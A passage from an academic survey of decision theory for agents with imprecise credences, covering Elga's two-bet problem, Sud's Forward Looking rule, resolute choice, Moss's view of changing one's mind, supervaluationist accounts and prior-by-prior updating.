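Sud calls the rule Forward Looking. It applies to an agent who faces a finite series of choices between two bets, knows the whole series in advance, and expects no change in her evidence or values. A sequence of acts is admissible if at least one function in her credal set ranks it no lower than any other sequence that is still open to her. An act is permissible if it meets two conditions:

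1. It begins some admissible sequence.
2. It is not sequence-dominated. An act is sequence-dominated if some permissible way of continuing after it would complete an inadmissible sequence, while another act available now yields an admissible sequence however she permissibly continues.

The definition of permissible acts refers to later permissible acts, but it isn't circular. No choice follows the last one, so one can first determine which acts are permissible there and then work backward.

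In the two-bet case, the last choice is about Bet B alone, and the agent may accept or refuse it. Looking ahead from Bet A, she sees that every sequence is admissible except refusing both bets. If she refuses Bet A, she may go on to refuse Bet B, which would complete the inadmissible sequence. If she accepts Bet A, she will end up with either both bets or Bet A alone, both of which are admissible. Refusing Bet A is therefore sequence-dominated, so she must accept it. Unlike a maximin agent, she remains free to refuse Bet B afterwards.

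The rule satisfies separability, since an agent who follows it considers only sequences that begin at the time of choice. It reduces to E-admissibility when she has one decision to make, and to ordinary expected utility when her credal set has one member. It is thus a way to answer Elga's original challenge while keeping the permissiveness many defenders of credal sets want.

The rule has the odd consequence that the order of the bets alone determines which one she must accept, although nothing she cares about depends on that order. If the bookmaker offers Bet B first, she must accept Bet B and may refuse Bet A. Sud notes that some people object to this, but he does not. The requirement has a purpose, because the first choice is the only one at which she can rule out the bad sequence without taking an earlier choice into account.

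Another objection raises the harder question of whether the rule should also protect her against other people's choices. Suppose Annie decides about Bet A and her twin Anjali decides about Bet B, but Annie receives the winnings and bears the losses from both. Anjali has the same opinions as Annie and cares only about how much money Annie gets. Forward Looking lets Annie refuse Bet A because the later act isn't hers, even though the same money is at stake. Sud replies that we do not find it irrational for the pair to refuse both bets, and that personal identity may matter to what rationality requires. This reply is hard to reconcile with his own defence of the rule, which compares it to the principle in game theory that a player should avoid a strategy if another strategy does at least as well whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. That principle gives Annie the same reason to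 guard against Anjali's refusal as against her own.

### The proof, and a game with six doors

Sud proves that the rule always works for a series of two-option choices between bets on a single proposition, H. Each choice has a pivot, the probability of H at which the two options are equally good. One option is better above the pivot and the other below it. The pivot is 0.6 for Bet A and 0.4 for Bet B.

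If no pivot lies inside the agent's range, all the functions agree on every choice and nothing can go wrong. Otherwise, let λ be the pivot of the last choice whose pivot lies inside the range. Sud shows that every act the rule permits is best according to the function that gives H probability λ. This holds at that choice because the function ranks both options equally, and at all later choices because all the functions agree about them.

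At an earlier choice, the functions again agree if the pivot lies outside the range, and the options tie at λ if the pivot equals λ. If the pivot is elsewhere in the range, the option that is best at λ is safe, because it can only lead to sequences that are best at λ. The other option is best only on the side of the pivot away from λ. The agent could follow it with an act that is best only on the opposite side of λ, and no single function ranks both acts best, so the option is sequence-dominated. Refusing Bet A and then Bet B is an example, since the first refusal is best only if *p* is at least 0.6 and the second only if *p* is at most 0.4. Here λ is 0.4, at which Bet A is worth $5 and Bet B nothing, so she must accept Bet A and may accept or refuse Bet B.

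The guarantee fails once the agent has three options at a time. Sud imagines a game show in which Michael picks one of Doors 1, 2 and 3, then one of Doors 4, 5 and 6, and receives what is behind both. Door 1 hides $9 if H is true and $5 if it is false, Door 2 hides $5 if H is true and $10 if it is false, and Door 3 hides $8 if H is true and $7 if it is false. Door 4 pays $4 if H is true and costs him $4 if it is false, Door 5 does the reverse, and Door 6 pays $2 either way. Michael has no idea whether H is true, and his credence in H ranges from 0 to 1.

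| Doors | Result if H | Result if not H | Best if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | $13 | $1 | 0.75 or more |
| 1 and 5 | $5 | $9 | never |
| 1 and 6 | $11 | $7 | from 2/3 to 0.75 |
| 2 and 4 | $9 | $6 | never |
| 2 and 5 | $1 | $14 | 0.25 or less |
| 2 and 6 | $7 | $12 | from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | $12 | $3 | never |
| 3 and 5 | $4 | $11 | never |
| 3 and 6 | $10 | $9 | from 0.5 to 2/3 |

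At the second choice Michael may open any of the three doors. Door 4 is best if H is very likely, Door 5 if it is very unlikely, and Door 6 in between. So if he starts with Door 1, he may go on to Door 5, which completes a sequence that no function ranks best. The same can happen if he starts with Door 2 and goes on to Door 4, or starts with Door 3 and goes on to Door 4 or Door 5. Since every first door can lead to such a sequence, none is sequence-dominated, and looking ahead doesn't help him.

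Nor are these sequences bad only in a technical sense. Doors 1 and 5 pay $2 less than Doors 2 and 6 if H is true and $3 less if it is false. Doors 2 and 4 pay less than Doors 1 and 6 in either case, and Doors 3 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6. Michael can forgo a sure gain whichever door he opens first, just as an agent does who refuses both of Elga's bets. (Doors 3 and 4 are a milder case, because no one alternative beats them at every probability.)

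Michael can apply maximin to this game without difficulty. Whichever door he opens first, opening Door 6 next gives him the highest guaranteed total, so he will choose it. He foresees this, compares the guaranteed totals for his possible first doors ($7, $7 and $9), and starts with Door 3, which guarantees $9.

The difficulty can arise even with two options at each step. Sud credits Seamus Bradley with an example of this kind, in which the agent's first choice changes her later options. Suppose she will choose between a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H, but must first add ten cents to one of them. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, she may then take either ticket, including the one she did not improve. If she takes that one, she would certainly have done better by adding the ten cents to it. This can happen whichever ticket she improves.

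Sud concludes that Elga's original argument is incomplete, but that replacing the two bets with the six doors can repair it. A defender of permissive rules can still point out that Michael's rule does not require him to choose badly. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2018) reports that he and Steele suggested that a theory must exclude only a sure loss that it would oblige an agent to accept. Sud's rule and E-admissibility would both meet this standard. But if Michael starts with Door 1 and picks his second door at random, he has a one in three chance of ending with less than he could have had for certain, and his theory gives him no advice that would reduce that risk.

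### Whether imprecise believers can foresee their own choices

Mahtani objects to the strategy of predicting one's later choices. Someone asked to pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day may waver. If she has to answer, she will do so on a whim, and she could easily have answered differently with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani calls such behaviour unstable. A person with an imprecise credence wavers over a range of prices, whereas someone betting on a fair coin wavers only at exactly 50 cents.

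Mahtani compares this with being shown a large jar of sweets for a moment and having to say whether it holds at least 150. A person can give an answer, but a coin toss or a passing feeling may decide it. Betting choices can change over time in the same way. Suppose a bookmaker offers a woman rain tickets at 50 and 51 cents, and she buys both. Five minutes later the betting slips have blown away, so the bookmaker repeats the offers. Mahtani thinks she might now decline both, although she has learned nothing new about the weather.

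Predicting such choices requires knowing how the coin will land or what is going on in the person's brain, and she rarely knows this about herself. The same problem arises with Elga's bets. After refusing Bet A, an agent who considers Bet B is in effect deciding whether to pay 40 cents for a dollar ticket on H, and 0.4 is well inside a credence range of 0.1 to 0.8. If she can't foresee that decision, she can't reason backwards from it. Mahtani allows that one could reconcile maximin with wavering, for instance by treating the agent's opinions as vague or the rule as a rough model. But on either view, the agent can no longer use the rule at the first bet to predict what she will do at the second.

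She therefore strengthens Elga's challenge. A rule for imprecise believers must accommodate their typically unstable betting and also imply that refusing both bets is irrational. Maximin fails the first requirement and E-admissibility fails the second.

How much this damages maximin depends on whether instability affects perfectly rational agents or only ordinary people. Elga's thesis is about perfectly rational agents, and an agent who follows maximin perfectly does not waver. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, she always declines both to buy and to issue the rain ticket at 45 cents. Mahtani asks what reason we would have to say that someone lacks a precise credence if her betting were perfectly stable. One reason is that no one with a precise credence who maximises expected value would reliably turn down both sides of the same bet at every price between 10 and 80 cents, as this agent does. The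 original case for ranges was also based on agents' evidence being thin, which does not require them to be indecisive. Mahtani calls instability a typical but not a necessary mark of imprecise credences, and mentions a possible agent who has arbitrarily decided to accept every bet that her evidence and preferences leave her free to accept or decline.

Mahtani replies that, whatever ideal agents are like, refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense. Ordinary sensible people waver but would not refuse both, and an account of ideal agents does not explain why. She makes the same point against Elga. If only irrational people bet unstably, almost everyone is irrational, and a technical standard of perfect rationality still does not explain why ordinary people take at least one of the bets. It is fair to demand that explanation from anyone who wants a single theory for ideal and ordinary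 agents. But the demand does not restore Elga's argument, which requires that no acceptable rule exist for an ideal agent with imprecise credences.

Even for ordinary people, the backward argument requires less self-knowledge than Mahtani supposes. Let *q* be the probability that the agent will accept Bet B if she has accepted Bet A, and suppose that every function in her set agrees on *q* and treats it as independent of H. If her credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value of accepting Bet A is 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 5. The lowest expected value of refusing it is at most zero. So she should accept Bet A if she thinks it more likely than not that she will accept Bet B afterwards. If her range runs from 0 to 1, she has to be more than two thirds confident. This is a modest requirement for someone who can see that accepting Bet B after Bet A guarantees her $5.

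Sud's rule doesn't require an agent to predict her later choices. She accepts Bet A because she can't tell what she will do about Bet B. The rule lets her waver over Bet B, whether she faces it alone or after accepting Bet A, but forbids her to refuse both bets. It therefore meets both of Mahtani's requirements in the case for which Mahtani designed them. The rule is weak in cases like the six doors, where maximin succeeds.

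*How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* discusses a proposal by Richard Bradley on which a rational but human agent with imprecise credences adopts a precise probability function as a stand-in when she has to choose, and abandons it afterwards. Her stand-in may therefore change between decisions. If she uses 0.8 for Bet A and 0.1 for Bet B, she will refuse both. To avoid this, she would need either to have a reason to keep the same stand-in for both decisions or to look ahead as Sud recommends.

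### Ambiguity aversion over time

A rule can also be too strict about sequences. Bradley shows this by turning Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones, into a sequence of choices. Someone will draw two marbles, replacing the first before drawing the second. The agent first chooses between a ticket that pays a dollar if the first marble is red and one that pays a dollar if it is blue. She then chooses between a ticket that pays if the second marble is not blue and one that pays if it is not red. She makes both choices before learning either result.

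An agent who is averse to ambiguity chooses "red" and then "not red", since she knows their chances are one third and two thirds. Maximin requires both choices. The lowest probability of blue is zero and the highest is two thirds, so the lowest expected values are 33 cents for "red" and nothing for "blue", and 67 cents for "not red" and 33 cents for "not blue". Foresight makes no difference, because the tickets do not hedge each other in a way that would change either choice.

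Let *b* be the probability of drawing a blue marble. The pair "red" and "not red" has an expected value of one dollar. If *b* is below one third, "red" and "not blue" are worth more, at 4/3 − *b* dollars. If *b* is above one third, "blue" and "not red" are worth more, at 2/3 + *b* dollars. A function ranks the cautious pair first only if it sets *b* to exactly one third, in which case all four pairs tie.

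Bradley argues that three rules designed to handle Elga's bets therefore cannot make sense of the cautious choices. One is Forward Looking. The other two are Sarah Moss's, in which the agent identifies with one function at a time, and Susanna Rinard's, in which an act is definitely impermissible if every function forbids it. All three exclude refusing both of Elga's bets because no single function recommends it, and they exclude a settled preference for known chances for the same reason.

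The tie at one third no longer helps once Bradley adds a third choice, between the "red" ticket and a "blue" ticket that pays slightly more than a dollar. Someone who dislikes ambiguity should still be able to prefer "red", but the only function that allowed the first two choices now ranks "blue" higher. Forward Looking has a worse problem if the improved "blue" ticket, paying $1.01, is available at the first choice. No function then ranks "red" followed by "not red" first, even in a tie, whereas the improved "blue" ticket belongs to an admissible pair whichever ticket the agent takes next. The rule therefore requires her to choose "blue" for one extra cent on the prize, which forbids the preference that was supposed to show why we need credal sets.

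Bradley warns that denying that ambiguity aversion is rational undermines a main motive for imprecise credences. He adds that people who reject ambiguity aversion often do so for reasons that count against imprecision altogether. He suggests it is more promising to reply that Elga's two bets depend on the same event, while the tickets depend on separate draws.

The results support the distinction, since an agent who refuses both of Elga's bets gives up a certain $5, while an agent who chooses "red" and "not red" gives up nothing guaranteed, and no other pair of tickets is better than hers according to every function. The three rules treat the two cases alike because they require at least one function to rank the whole sequence best. Maximality applied to whole sequences would distinguish the cases, since it forbids refusing both bets but permits choosing "red" and "not red". A version of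 Sud's rule that judged sequences by maximality could do the same, though it would still fail in the case of Michael and the six doors, and Sud's proof would need reworking.

Sophisticated maximin handles the two bets, the six doors and the urn, but it has trouble with the value of information, and Bradley also thinks it is too precise. It ranks every option against every other, so an agent who follows it is never without a preference, although one reason for adopting a credal set was to represent people who suspend judgement. This objection doesn't favour precise credences, because no rule for them allows a strict preference for known chances in Ellsberg's urn.

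## Letting earlier choices bind later ones

An agent who has refused Bet A can still avoid refusing both bets by accepting Bet B. Sud's rule protects her by restricting her choice about Bet A. Other proposals leave that choice open and restrict her later choice about Bet B.

This approach also works where looking ahead fails. In Sud's game with six doors, every first door could lead Michael to a bad pair. If his first choice limits his second, he can start with any first door and then avoid the doors that would complete a bad pair. After Door 1 he may open Door 4 or Door 6, after Door 2 he may open Door 5 or Door 6, and after Door 3 he must open Door 6.

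### Narrowing, planning and judging sequences

One proposal is that an agent's opinions become more precise when she acts. Elga suggests a version in which she drops from her credal set every function on which her latest choice did not maximize expected value. If her range for H is 0.1 to 0.8 and she refuses Bet A, she keeps only the functions that give H at least 0.6. Bet B is then worth between $5 and $10 to her, so she must accept it. If she accepts Bet A instead, her range becomes 0.1 to 0.6, and she may still accept or refuse Bet B.

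Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion without evidence. Suppose her credence in rain is so imprecise that she may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. On the narrowing proposal, she becomes confident of rain if she puts on the poncho and confident of dry weather if she puts on the jacket. But she knows that her clothes don't affect the weather and that she has no special ability to sense coming rain. The change would also affect her other decisions. If the poncho is worth wearing only when the probability of rain is at least 0.5, putting it on narrows her range to 0.5 to 0.8. She would then have to buy a 49-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, though she was free to decline the ticket a minute earlier.

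The planning proposal, which Tom Dougherty described to Elga without endorsing, does not change the agent's opinions. Whenever an agent with imprecise credences acts, she also forms a plan to make her later acts fit that one, and she follows the plan unless something unforeseen happens. For example, if she refuses Bet A, she plans to accept Bet B, and then does.

Elga adapts a third proposal from Caspar Hare and from a principle that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice. The proposal applies standards of rationality to sequences of acts as well as to single acts. An agent may refuse either Bet A or Bet B, but not both. A natural test applies Sud's standard for admissible sequences to all the sequences open to her at the start. Mahtani thinks that her argument from unstable betting does not undermine rules about plans and sequences, because these rules let an agent waver over either bet when it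 is offered alone.

### Sally's choice about Bet B

Elga replies to the proposals about plans and sequences with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one situation, Sally has refused Bet A and the bookmaker now offers her Bet B. In the other, the bookmaker offers her only Bet B. The planning proposal lets her refuse Bet B if it is the only offer, but not if she has already refused Bet A. Elga uses the argument for separability to object that rationality cannot require different things of her in the two situations, because her opinions and the possible results of Bet B are the same in both.

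One possible reason to treat the two situations differently is that refusing Bet B would break Sally's plan in only one of them. Elga asks whether she minds breaking plans. If doing so makes her feel guilty, or if reconsidering takes effort, she cares about something besides money, which changes the example. If she doesn't mind, Elga finds it mysterious why breaking the plan should count against refusing, since a bare rule against breaking plans seems to him no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

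The sequence proposal may seem to escape this reply, because it allows the single act of refusing Bet B in both situations. But it also holds that a perfectly rational agent avoids irrational sequences. If Sally has refused Bet A, she can't go on to refuse Bet B and remain perfectly rational, whereas she can if Bet B is the only offer. (Elga's paper accidentally swaps the two situations at this point, and his errata correct the slip.)

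A defender could distinguish Sally's present choice from her record. When she refuses Bet B after refusing Bet A, her present choice may be as good as in the other situation, even though her record now contains a bad combination. This distinction respects separability, but it gives her no reason to accept Bet B. To protect her from the bad combination, the proposal must imply that the second refusal is wrong when she makes it, and Elga's objection then applies.

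The case of Sally doesn't count against narrowing. If Sally's opinions narrow, she believes something different about the rain after she refuses Bet A, so the two situations are no longer alike. Elga therefore has to rely on his separate objection that narrowing involves changing one's mind without evidence.

### Whether separability begs the question

Separability costs a precise believer nothing. Suppose she will learn which of several events A₁, A₂ and so on has occurred before she makes her next choice. As Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes, the expected utility of her plan is then a sum with one term for each event:

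E(plan) = Σⱼ p(Aⱼ) × E(plan given Aⱼ)

A precise believer maximises the total by maximising each term separately. What she would have done after A₂ therefore makes no difference to what she should do after A₁, and choosing well at every stage gives her the best complete plan. An imprecise believer can't rely on this. If she must satisfy separability and never carry out a unanimously worse plan, only precise credences ensure that she can do both in every tree. But she can reasonably ask why she should accept both demands.

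Elga's reason for separability does not mention probability, though, so he is not simply assuming his conclusion. He argues that facts Sally doesn't care about should make no difference to what she ought to do. This is hard to deny when the things she does care about settle what she should do, but here they don't, because some probability functions in her set favour Bet B and others oppose it. A defender of plans can say that an earlier choice may settle what her values and opinions leave open. For example, a writer who can't choose between British and American spelling may pick one for the first chapter and keep to it in the second.

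The comparison is imperfect, because such a writer wants the chapters to match. Sally wants only money, and once she has refused Bet A, she can no longer get the guaranteed $5. Accepting Bet B could then lose her $10, so following her plan does not have a higher expected value than breaking it on every function in her set. The advantage appears only when we compare whole plans from the outset, where refusing both bets is worse than taking both. A defence of binding choices has to explain why that earlier comparison should still matter to her.

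### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice is the best-known attempt to explain this. In the passage Jaffray quotes, McClennen describes a "cooperative arrangement" between a person's present self and her future selves. Resolute choice theorists, including David Gauthier, point to circumstances in which people who keep their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. A person who can rely on herself to follow through has more plans available, so her reason for keeping a plan comes from the benefits of being someone who keeps them.

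Michael Bratman's objection to resolute choice, which Elga finds convincing, adapts one that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that would be most useful if generally followed. Smart called it rule worship to obey such a rule even when breaking it would do more good. Similarly, even if it is useful to be a person who keeps her plans, that doesn't obviously give her a reason to keep a plan when something else would now serve her better. McClennen and Laura DeHelian replied in defense of resolute choice.

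The objection has less force in Sally's case than in the usual cases. A permissive rule leaves her free to accept or refuse Bet B, so following her plan only requires her to take one of two options she can't rank, never one she now judges worse. An agent who follows maximin may have to give up much more.

Jaffray shows this with Ellsberg's urn, with black balls in place of the blue marbles. His agent uses Choquet expected utility, a rule related to maximin that weights gains by numbers that need not add up as probabilities do. Maximin gives the same results here. Someone will toss a fair coin and draw a ball. The agent's options, with a small bonus in round dollars, are as follows.

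- Down: receive $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- Up: see how the coin lands, then choose between two tickets. One pays $100 if the ball is red. The other pays $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

If she goes Up and takes black after heads and yellow after tails, she receives exactly $1 more than Down would have paid, whatever happens. But once the coin has landed heads, the red ticket has an expected value of $33.33, while the black ticket's lowest expected value is $2, since there may be no black balls. Maximin therefore requires red, and it requires red after tails for the same reason. A sophisticated agent foresees this and values Up at $33.33. She values Down at $34.33, because her chance of winning its large prize is exactly one third: ½ × *b* + ½ × (2/3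 − *b*) = 1/3, where *b* is the probability of black. She therefore chooses Down, even though going Up and taking black after heads and yellow after tails would have paid her $1 more whatever happened.

So although foresight keeps a maximin agent from refusing both of Elga's bets, it does not protect her here. The best plan is to hedge by betting on black after one result of the toss and on yellow after the other. Once the coin has landed, only one of the two bets remains, and its odds are unknown.

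A resolute agent goes Up and takes the black ticket after heads, although the red ticket's lowest expected value is then $31.33 higher. What she should do after heads also depends on what she would have done after tails. In Jaffray's variant, she chooses between the red and black tickets after either result, and Down pays nothing. Taking black after either result has a lowest expected value of $2, compared with $33.33 for taking red, so the best plan is to take red. The tickets on offer after heads are the same in both versions, but a resolute agent takes black in the original and red in the variant.

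### Jaffray's methods for choosing a plan

An agent can carry out resolute choice by finding the best complete plan at the start and never reconsidering it. Jaffray sees two difficulties. There may be far too many plans for the agent to compare directly, and she may later disagree with the plan she has to follow. He therefore looks for milder forms of cooperation that should still keep her from choosing a dominated plan. A plan is dominated if another available plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case.

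The mildest rule of this kind is justifiable choice. The agent deletes every branch of the decision tree that no undominated plan could lead her to take, then reasons backwards through the rest. This stops money pumps, because paying to return to an earlier position cannot be part of an undominated plan. For a similar reason, she never pays to avoid information. In Elga's two-bet case, she may refuse Bet A, but she cannot then refuse Bet B, because that branch was deleted for paying $5 less than taking both bets.

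Jaffray's second example shows that justifiable choice can still lead to a dominated plan. When chance events separate the choices, an agent can combine acts from different undominated plans, and the combination may be dominated even though each act is justifiable. The urn case shows a related weakness, since the agent there carries out a unanimously worse plan. After deleting Down, she goes Up and takes red after either result. This plan isn't dominated, because a red ball may come out, but every function in her credal set values it at $33.33 and values taking black and then yellow at $35.33.

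In Jaffray's stronger method, the agent starts with a list of probability functions that each give every possible state some positive probability. For each function, she finds the plan with the highest expected value, which she can do by ordinary backward reasoning. None of these plans is dominated. She then works back through the decision tree, using her own rule to choose among these plans at each point, but she never joins the start of one plan to the end of another.

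This guarantees an undominated plan, but her later selves may have to make large sacrifices. Jaffray therefore considers a version that limits how much each later self will give up, and points out that it can fail to find any plan. This happens in the urn case if she uses only functions from her credal set and no later self will sacrifice more than $10. Every plan that is best according to one of these functions includes the black ticket after heads or the yellow ticket after tails, and either ticket requires a later self to sacrifice $31.33 in lowest expected value.

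Jaffray's methods show that an agent can be resolute with a manageable amount of calculation. They do not answer the rule-worship objection, because Jaffray assumes that the agent's successive selves are willing to cooperate. He finds this plausible because the selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

### Acting on one probability and changing one's mind

A rule that binds later choices to earlier ones also needs a time limit. It would be strange if refusing a bet in one's youth settled which bets one may refuse in old age. Sarah Moss ties the limit to the agent's state of mind, and *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) explains and develops her view. On her view, when a person with an imprecise credence acts, she identifies with one precise credence within the range and maximises expected utility according to it. If Sally refuses Bet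 A because she identifies with a credence of 0.7 in rain, and has not changed her mind when Bet B arrives, she must accept Bet B, which has an expected value of $7.50 at that credence.

Moss thinks a person may change which credence she identifies with without new evidence. In her example, your elderly mother must move in with either you or your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. After agonising, you conclude it would be with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the tickets. The next morning you have second thoughts. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you would need the miles to visit her. Accepting both trades would have left you one bus ticket better off. Moss thinks your refusals were rational, and would have been even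 if you had known all along that both offers were coming.

Moss holds that refusing both of Elga's bets is usually irrational because people can't normally change their minds within moments and without effort. If the bookmaker waited until the next day to offer the second bet, Sally could rationally refuse both, even though her credal set had not changed and she knew about both offers in advance. Moss therefore rejects Elga's conviction that knowingly passing up a sure gain is always a mistake.

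Lennertz proposes that to identify with a credence of *n* in a claim is to accept that its probability is *n*. Here, accepting something means taking it for granted in a particular piece of reasoning, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that her client is innocent, and someone planning a building project may accept that each job will cost the highest figure in the contractor's estimate. What a person accepts can vary with context and practical needs, and is partly under her control.

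The norm for imprecise believers then follows from a general norm of acting on what one rationally accepts. It even lets an agent accept some probabilities outside her range. If a complicated weather model leaves a hiker with a credence of 51.073% to 54.924% in rain, Lennertz thinks she may accept 50% when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because 50% is simpler and makes no significant difference.

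This account avoids Elga's objection to narrowing. Someone who puts on the poncho proceeds as if rain were likely, but her opinion about the weather does not change. Lennertz can also use the account to answer the suspicion that Moss's agent simply has precise credences that keep changing. The agent's imprecise credence persists through all her decisions, and only her practical attitude changes.

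Lennertz is unsure whether people can switch quickly, but thinks it irrational to do so, because someone who keeps changing what she accepts becomes too divided to deliberate or act. This argument fits a person who goes back and forth many times, but it is less clear why it applies to Sally, who needs to switch only once to refuse both bets. A ban on quick switching also rules out the cautious choices in Bradley's sequence of Ellsberg bets, and Moss's allies may want to defend those choices.

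Williams (2014), in *Decision Making under Indeterminacy*, describes a similar choice between two answers to Elga. In the first, the agent stays uncertain and keeps track of her past acts so that later ones don't conflict with them. She then has to answer Elga's question about why Sally's past should matter. In the second, the agent makes up her mind arbitrarily when she has to act. She then has to explain how an arbitrary judgement can be rational, and what happens if she later makes a different one.

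### Refusals that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong

The proposals so far assume that each refusal is either permissible or not. Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) and Roberts's *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* drop this assumption. Both use supervaluationism, a theory of vague words such as "bald". There are many acceptable places to draw the line between bald and not bald. According to the theory, a sentence is determinately true if it is true for all of these places, determinately false if it is false for all of them, and indeterminate otherwise.

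Rinard and Roberts treat the functions in a credal set as acceptable ways of making an agent's credence precise. An act is determinately permissible if it maximises expected utility according to every function, and determinately impermissible if it does so according to none. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. These rules give the following results for Elga's bets, apart from ties at exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

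| Probability of H | Refusing Bet A | Refusing Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | wrong | permissible |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | wrong | wrong |
| above 0.6 | permissible | wrong |

Each column contains both verdicts, so if the agent's range is 0.1 to 0.8, it is indeterminate, for each refusal, whether it is wrong. But every row contains at least one "wrong", so if she refuses both bets, she has determinately made a mistake, although it is indeterminate which refusal it was.

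Roberts argues that this also answers Elga's point about Sally. After she refuses Bet A, it is indeterminate whether she should accept Bet B, just as it is when Bet B is the only offer. If we make her credence precise at 0.3, she was wrong to refuse Bet A, and accepting Bet B would be a second mistake. If we make it precise at 0.7, she was right to refuse Bet A and should accept Bet B. Refusing both bets would make it certain that she had gone wrong, but she need not accept Bet B on that account, since at 0.3 her mistake was refusing Bet A. Rationality therefore requires the same of her whether or not she was offered Bet A first, so separability holds.

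This is the only answer here that preserves both separability and Elga's main premise without requiring the agent to look ahead, but it gives her little help in choosing. At the first bet she can see that refusing both would be a mistake, but no other combination is determinately permissible. Even after she has refused Bet A, the theory gives her no instruction to accept Bet B. Sud's rule at least gives her a definite instruction to accept the first bet.

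Roberts also concedes something to Elga by saying that some particular number is the agent's credence, although it may be indeterminate which. She then determinately has a precise credence. This does not fit easily with the view that thin evidence makes every precise credence inappropriate, though Roberts can reply that no particular number is determinately hers. Another difficulty is Bradley's complaint that theories of this kind cannot make sense of caution in Ellsberg's urn. Karge (2021) modifies supervaluationism to answer both this complaint and Elga's.

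### The sweetening case

Similar trouble arises with any two options, A and B, that an agent cannot rank. Let A+ be a slightly improved, or sweetened, version of A. As with the ticket sold for 40 cents and bought back for 41, the improvement doesn't make A+ better than B. An agent who holds A+ may trade it for B, because she can't rank them, and then trade B for A for the same reason. She ends up with A, although she began with A+, which is better.

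For example, let A be a ticket that pays a dollar if H is true, A+ the same ticket with five cents attached, and B a ticket that pays a dollar if H is false. Suppose an agent's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Trading A+ for B has the higher expected value if the probability of H is below 0.475, and trading B for A has the higher expected value if it is above 0.5. No probability function favours both trades, and an agent who makes both loses five cents whether or not H is true, because she ends up with A instead of A+. An agent who follows maximin makes only the first trade, because the lowest expected values are 15 cents for A+, 20 cents for B and 10 cents for A.

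Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses trades of this kind to argue that a rational person can rank any two options. If the agent's rule is permissive, her preferences allow both trades but don't require them. The obvious defence is that someone who has given up A+ should not then accept A. Gustafsson appeals to separability to reject this defence. Someone who started with B could accept A, so someone who traded A+ for B should be free to accept it too.

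Elliott Thornley replies in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that an agent who can't rank all her options can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. She may then trade A+ for B, but will refuse to trade B for A. Looking ahead, as Sud recommends, would also prevent the loss, but it would make her keep A+, whereas Thornley's policy lets her choose B.

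The policy always leaves her a permitted choice, as long as her rankings are transitive and she can always keep what she has. Suppose nothing she has turned down ranks above what she holds. She can accept a new offer if it ranks above what she holds, and decline it otherwise. If she accepts, nothing she turned down earlier can rank above the offer, because by transitivity it would also rank above what she was holding. She needs to remember her past choices but not to foresee later offers.

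If the policy covers only single offers, she can still refuse both of Elga's bets. She turns down Bet A and then Bet B, neither of which alone ranks above having no bet, but she never turns down the pair as one option. To avoid that result, she must also count the combinations her earlier choices have ruled out, which requires knowing the decision tree in advance. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal rule of this more demanding kind, meant to keep agents with unranked options from carrying out a plan worse than another they could have followed.

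Such a rule can work in a finite tree without chance events. If her rankings are transitive, at least one of the final results she can reach from the start ranks below none of the others. She can begin with a branch that leads to such a result, and at each later choice take only branches from which she can still reach one. In Elga's case, she may refuse Bet A but must then accept Bet B. If chance events come between her choices, checking individual branches is not enough, because she can combine parts of different good plans into a bad one, as in Jaffray's example. So she has to settle on a whole plan, including what she would do if events turned out differently.

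Binding choices have another drawback, which grows with the number of decisions. Suppose Sally's evidence about Saturday's weather stays the same all week while people offer her tickets that pay a dollar if it rains, at various prices. Her range is 0.1 to 0.8, so at first she may accept or decline any ticket priced between 10 and 80 cents. She buys one at 38 cents and declines one at 42. If she then bought one at 45 cents, she would pay three cents more than she would have paid for the identical ticket she declined, so a binding rule forbids it. By the same reasoning, she may no longer decline a ticket at 35 cents. She must now act almost as if she had a precise credence of about 0.4, although nothing in her evidence favours that number over 0.3 or 0.6. On Moss's view, she could change her mind on Thursday and buy at 45 cents, but she would then certainly end up three cents worse off than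 if she had bought at 42.

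## How new evidence can reverse a plan and cause a sure loss

Elga's agent learns nothing between Bet A and Bet B, and Sally's evidence about Saturday stays the same all week. When evidence arrives between two choices, an imprecise believer needs a rule for revising her credal set as well as a rule for acting on it. If she combines maximin with the usual revision rule, she may accept a bet and then, whatever she learns, pay to get out of it.

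### Updating every function in the set

A precise believer who learns that B is true replaces her probability for each claim A with her conditional probability, p(A | B) = p(A and B) / p(B). Prior-by-prior updating does the same to every function in a credal set P:

P after learning B = { p(· | B) : p in P and p(B) > 0 }

In Joyce's committee, each member updates her own opinions separately, and a member is removed only if she had given B probability zero. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe this as perhaps the standard way to update a set, though they argue that no method is right for every set. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) calls this member-by-member updating "generalized Bayes' updating".

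New evidence often changes an imprecise credence as one would expect. Suppose a person's credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and she hears a forecast that is right nine times in ten, whether or not it rains. If the forecast is for rain, her range becomes 0.5 to about 0.97. If it is for dry weather, the range becomes about 0.01 to 0.31. Either way, the range shifts toward the forecast and narrows.

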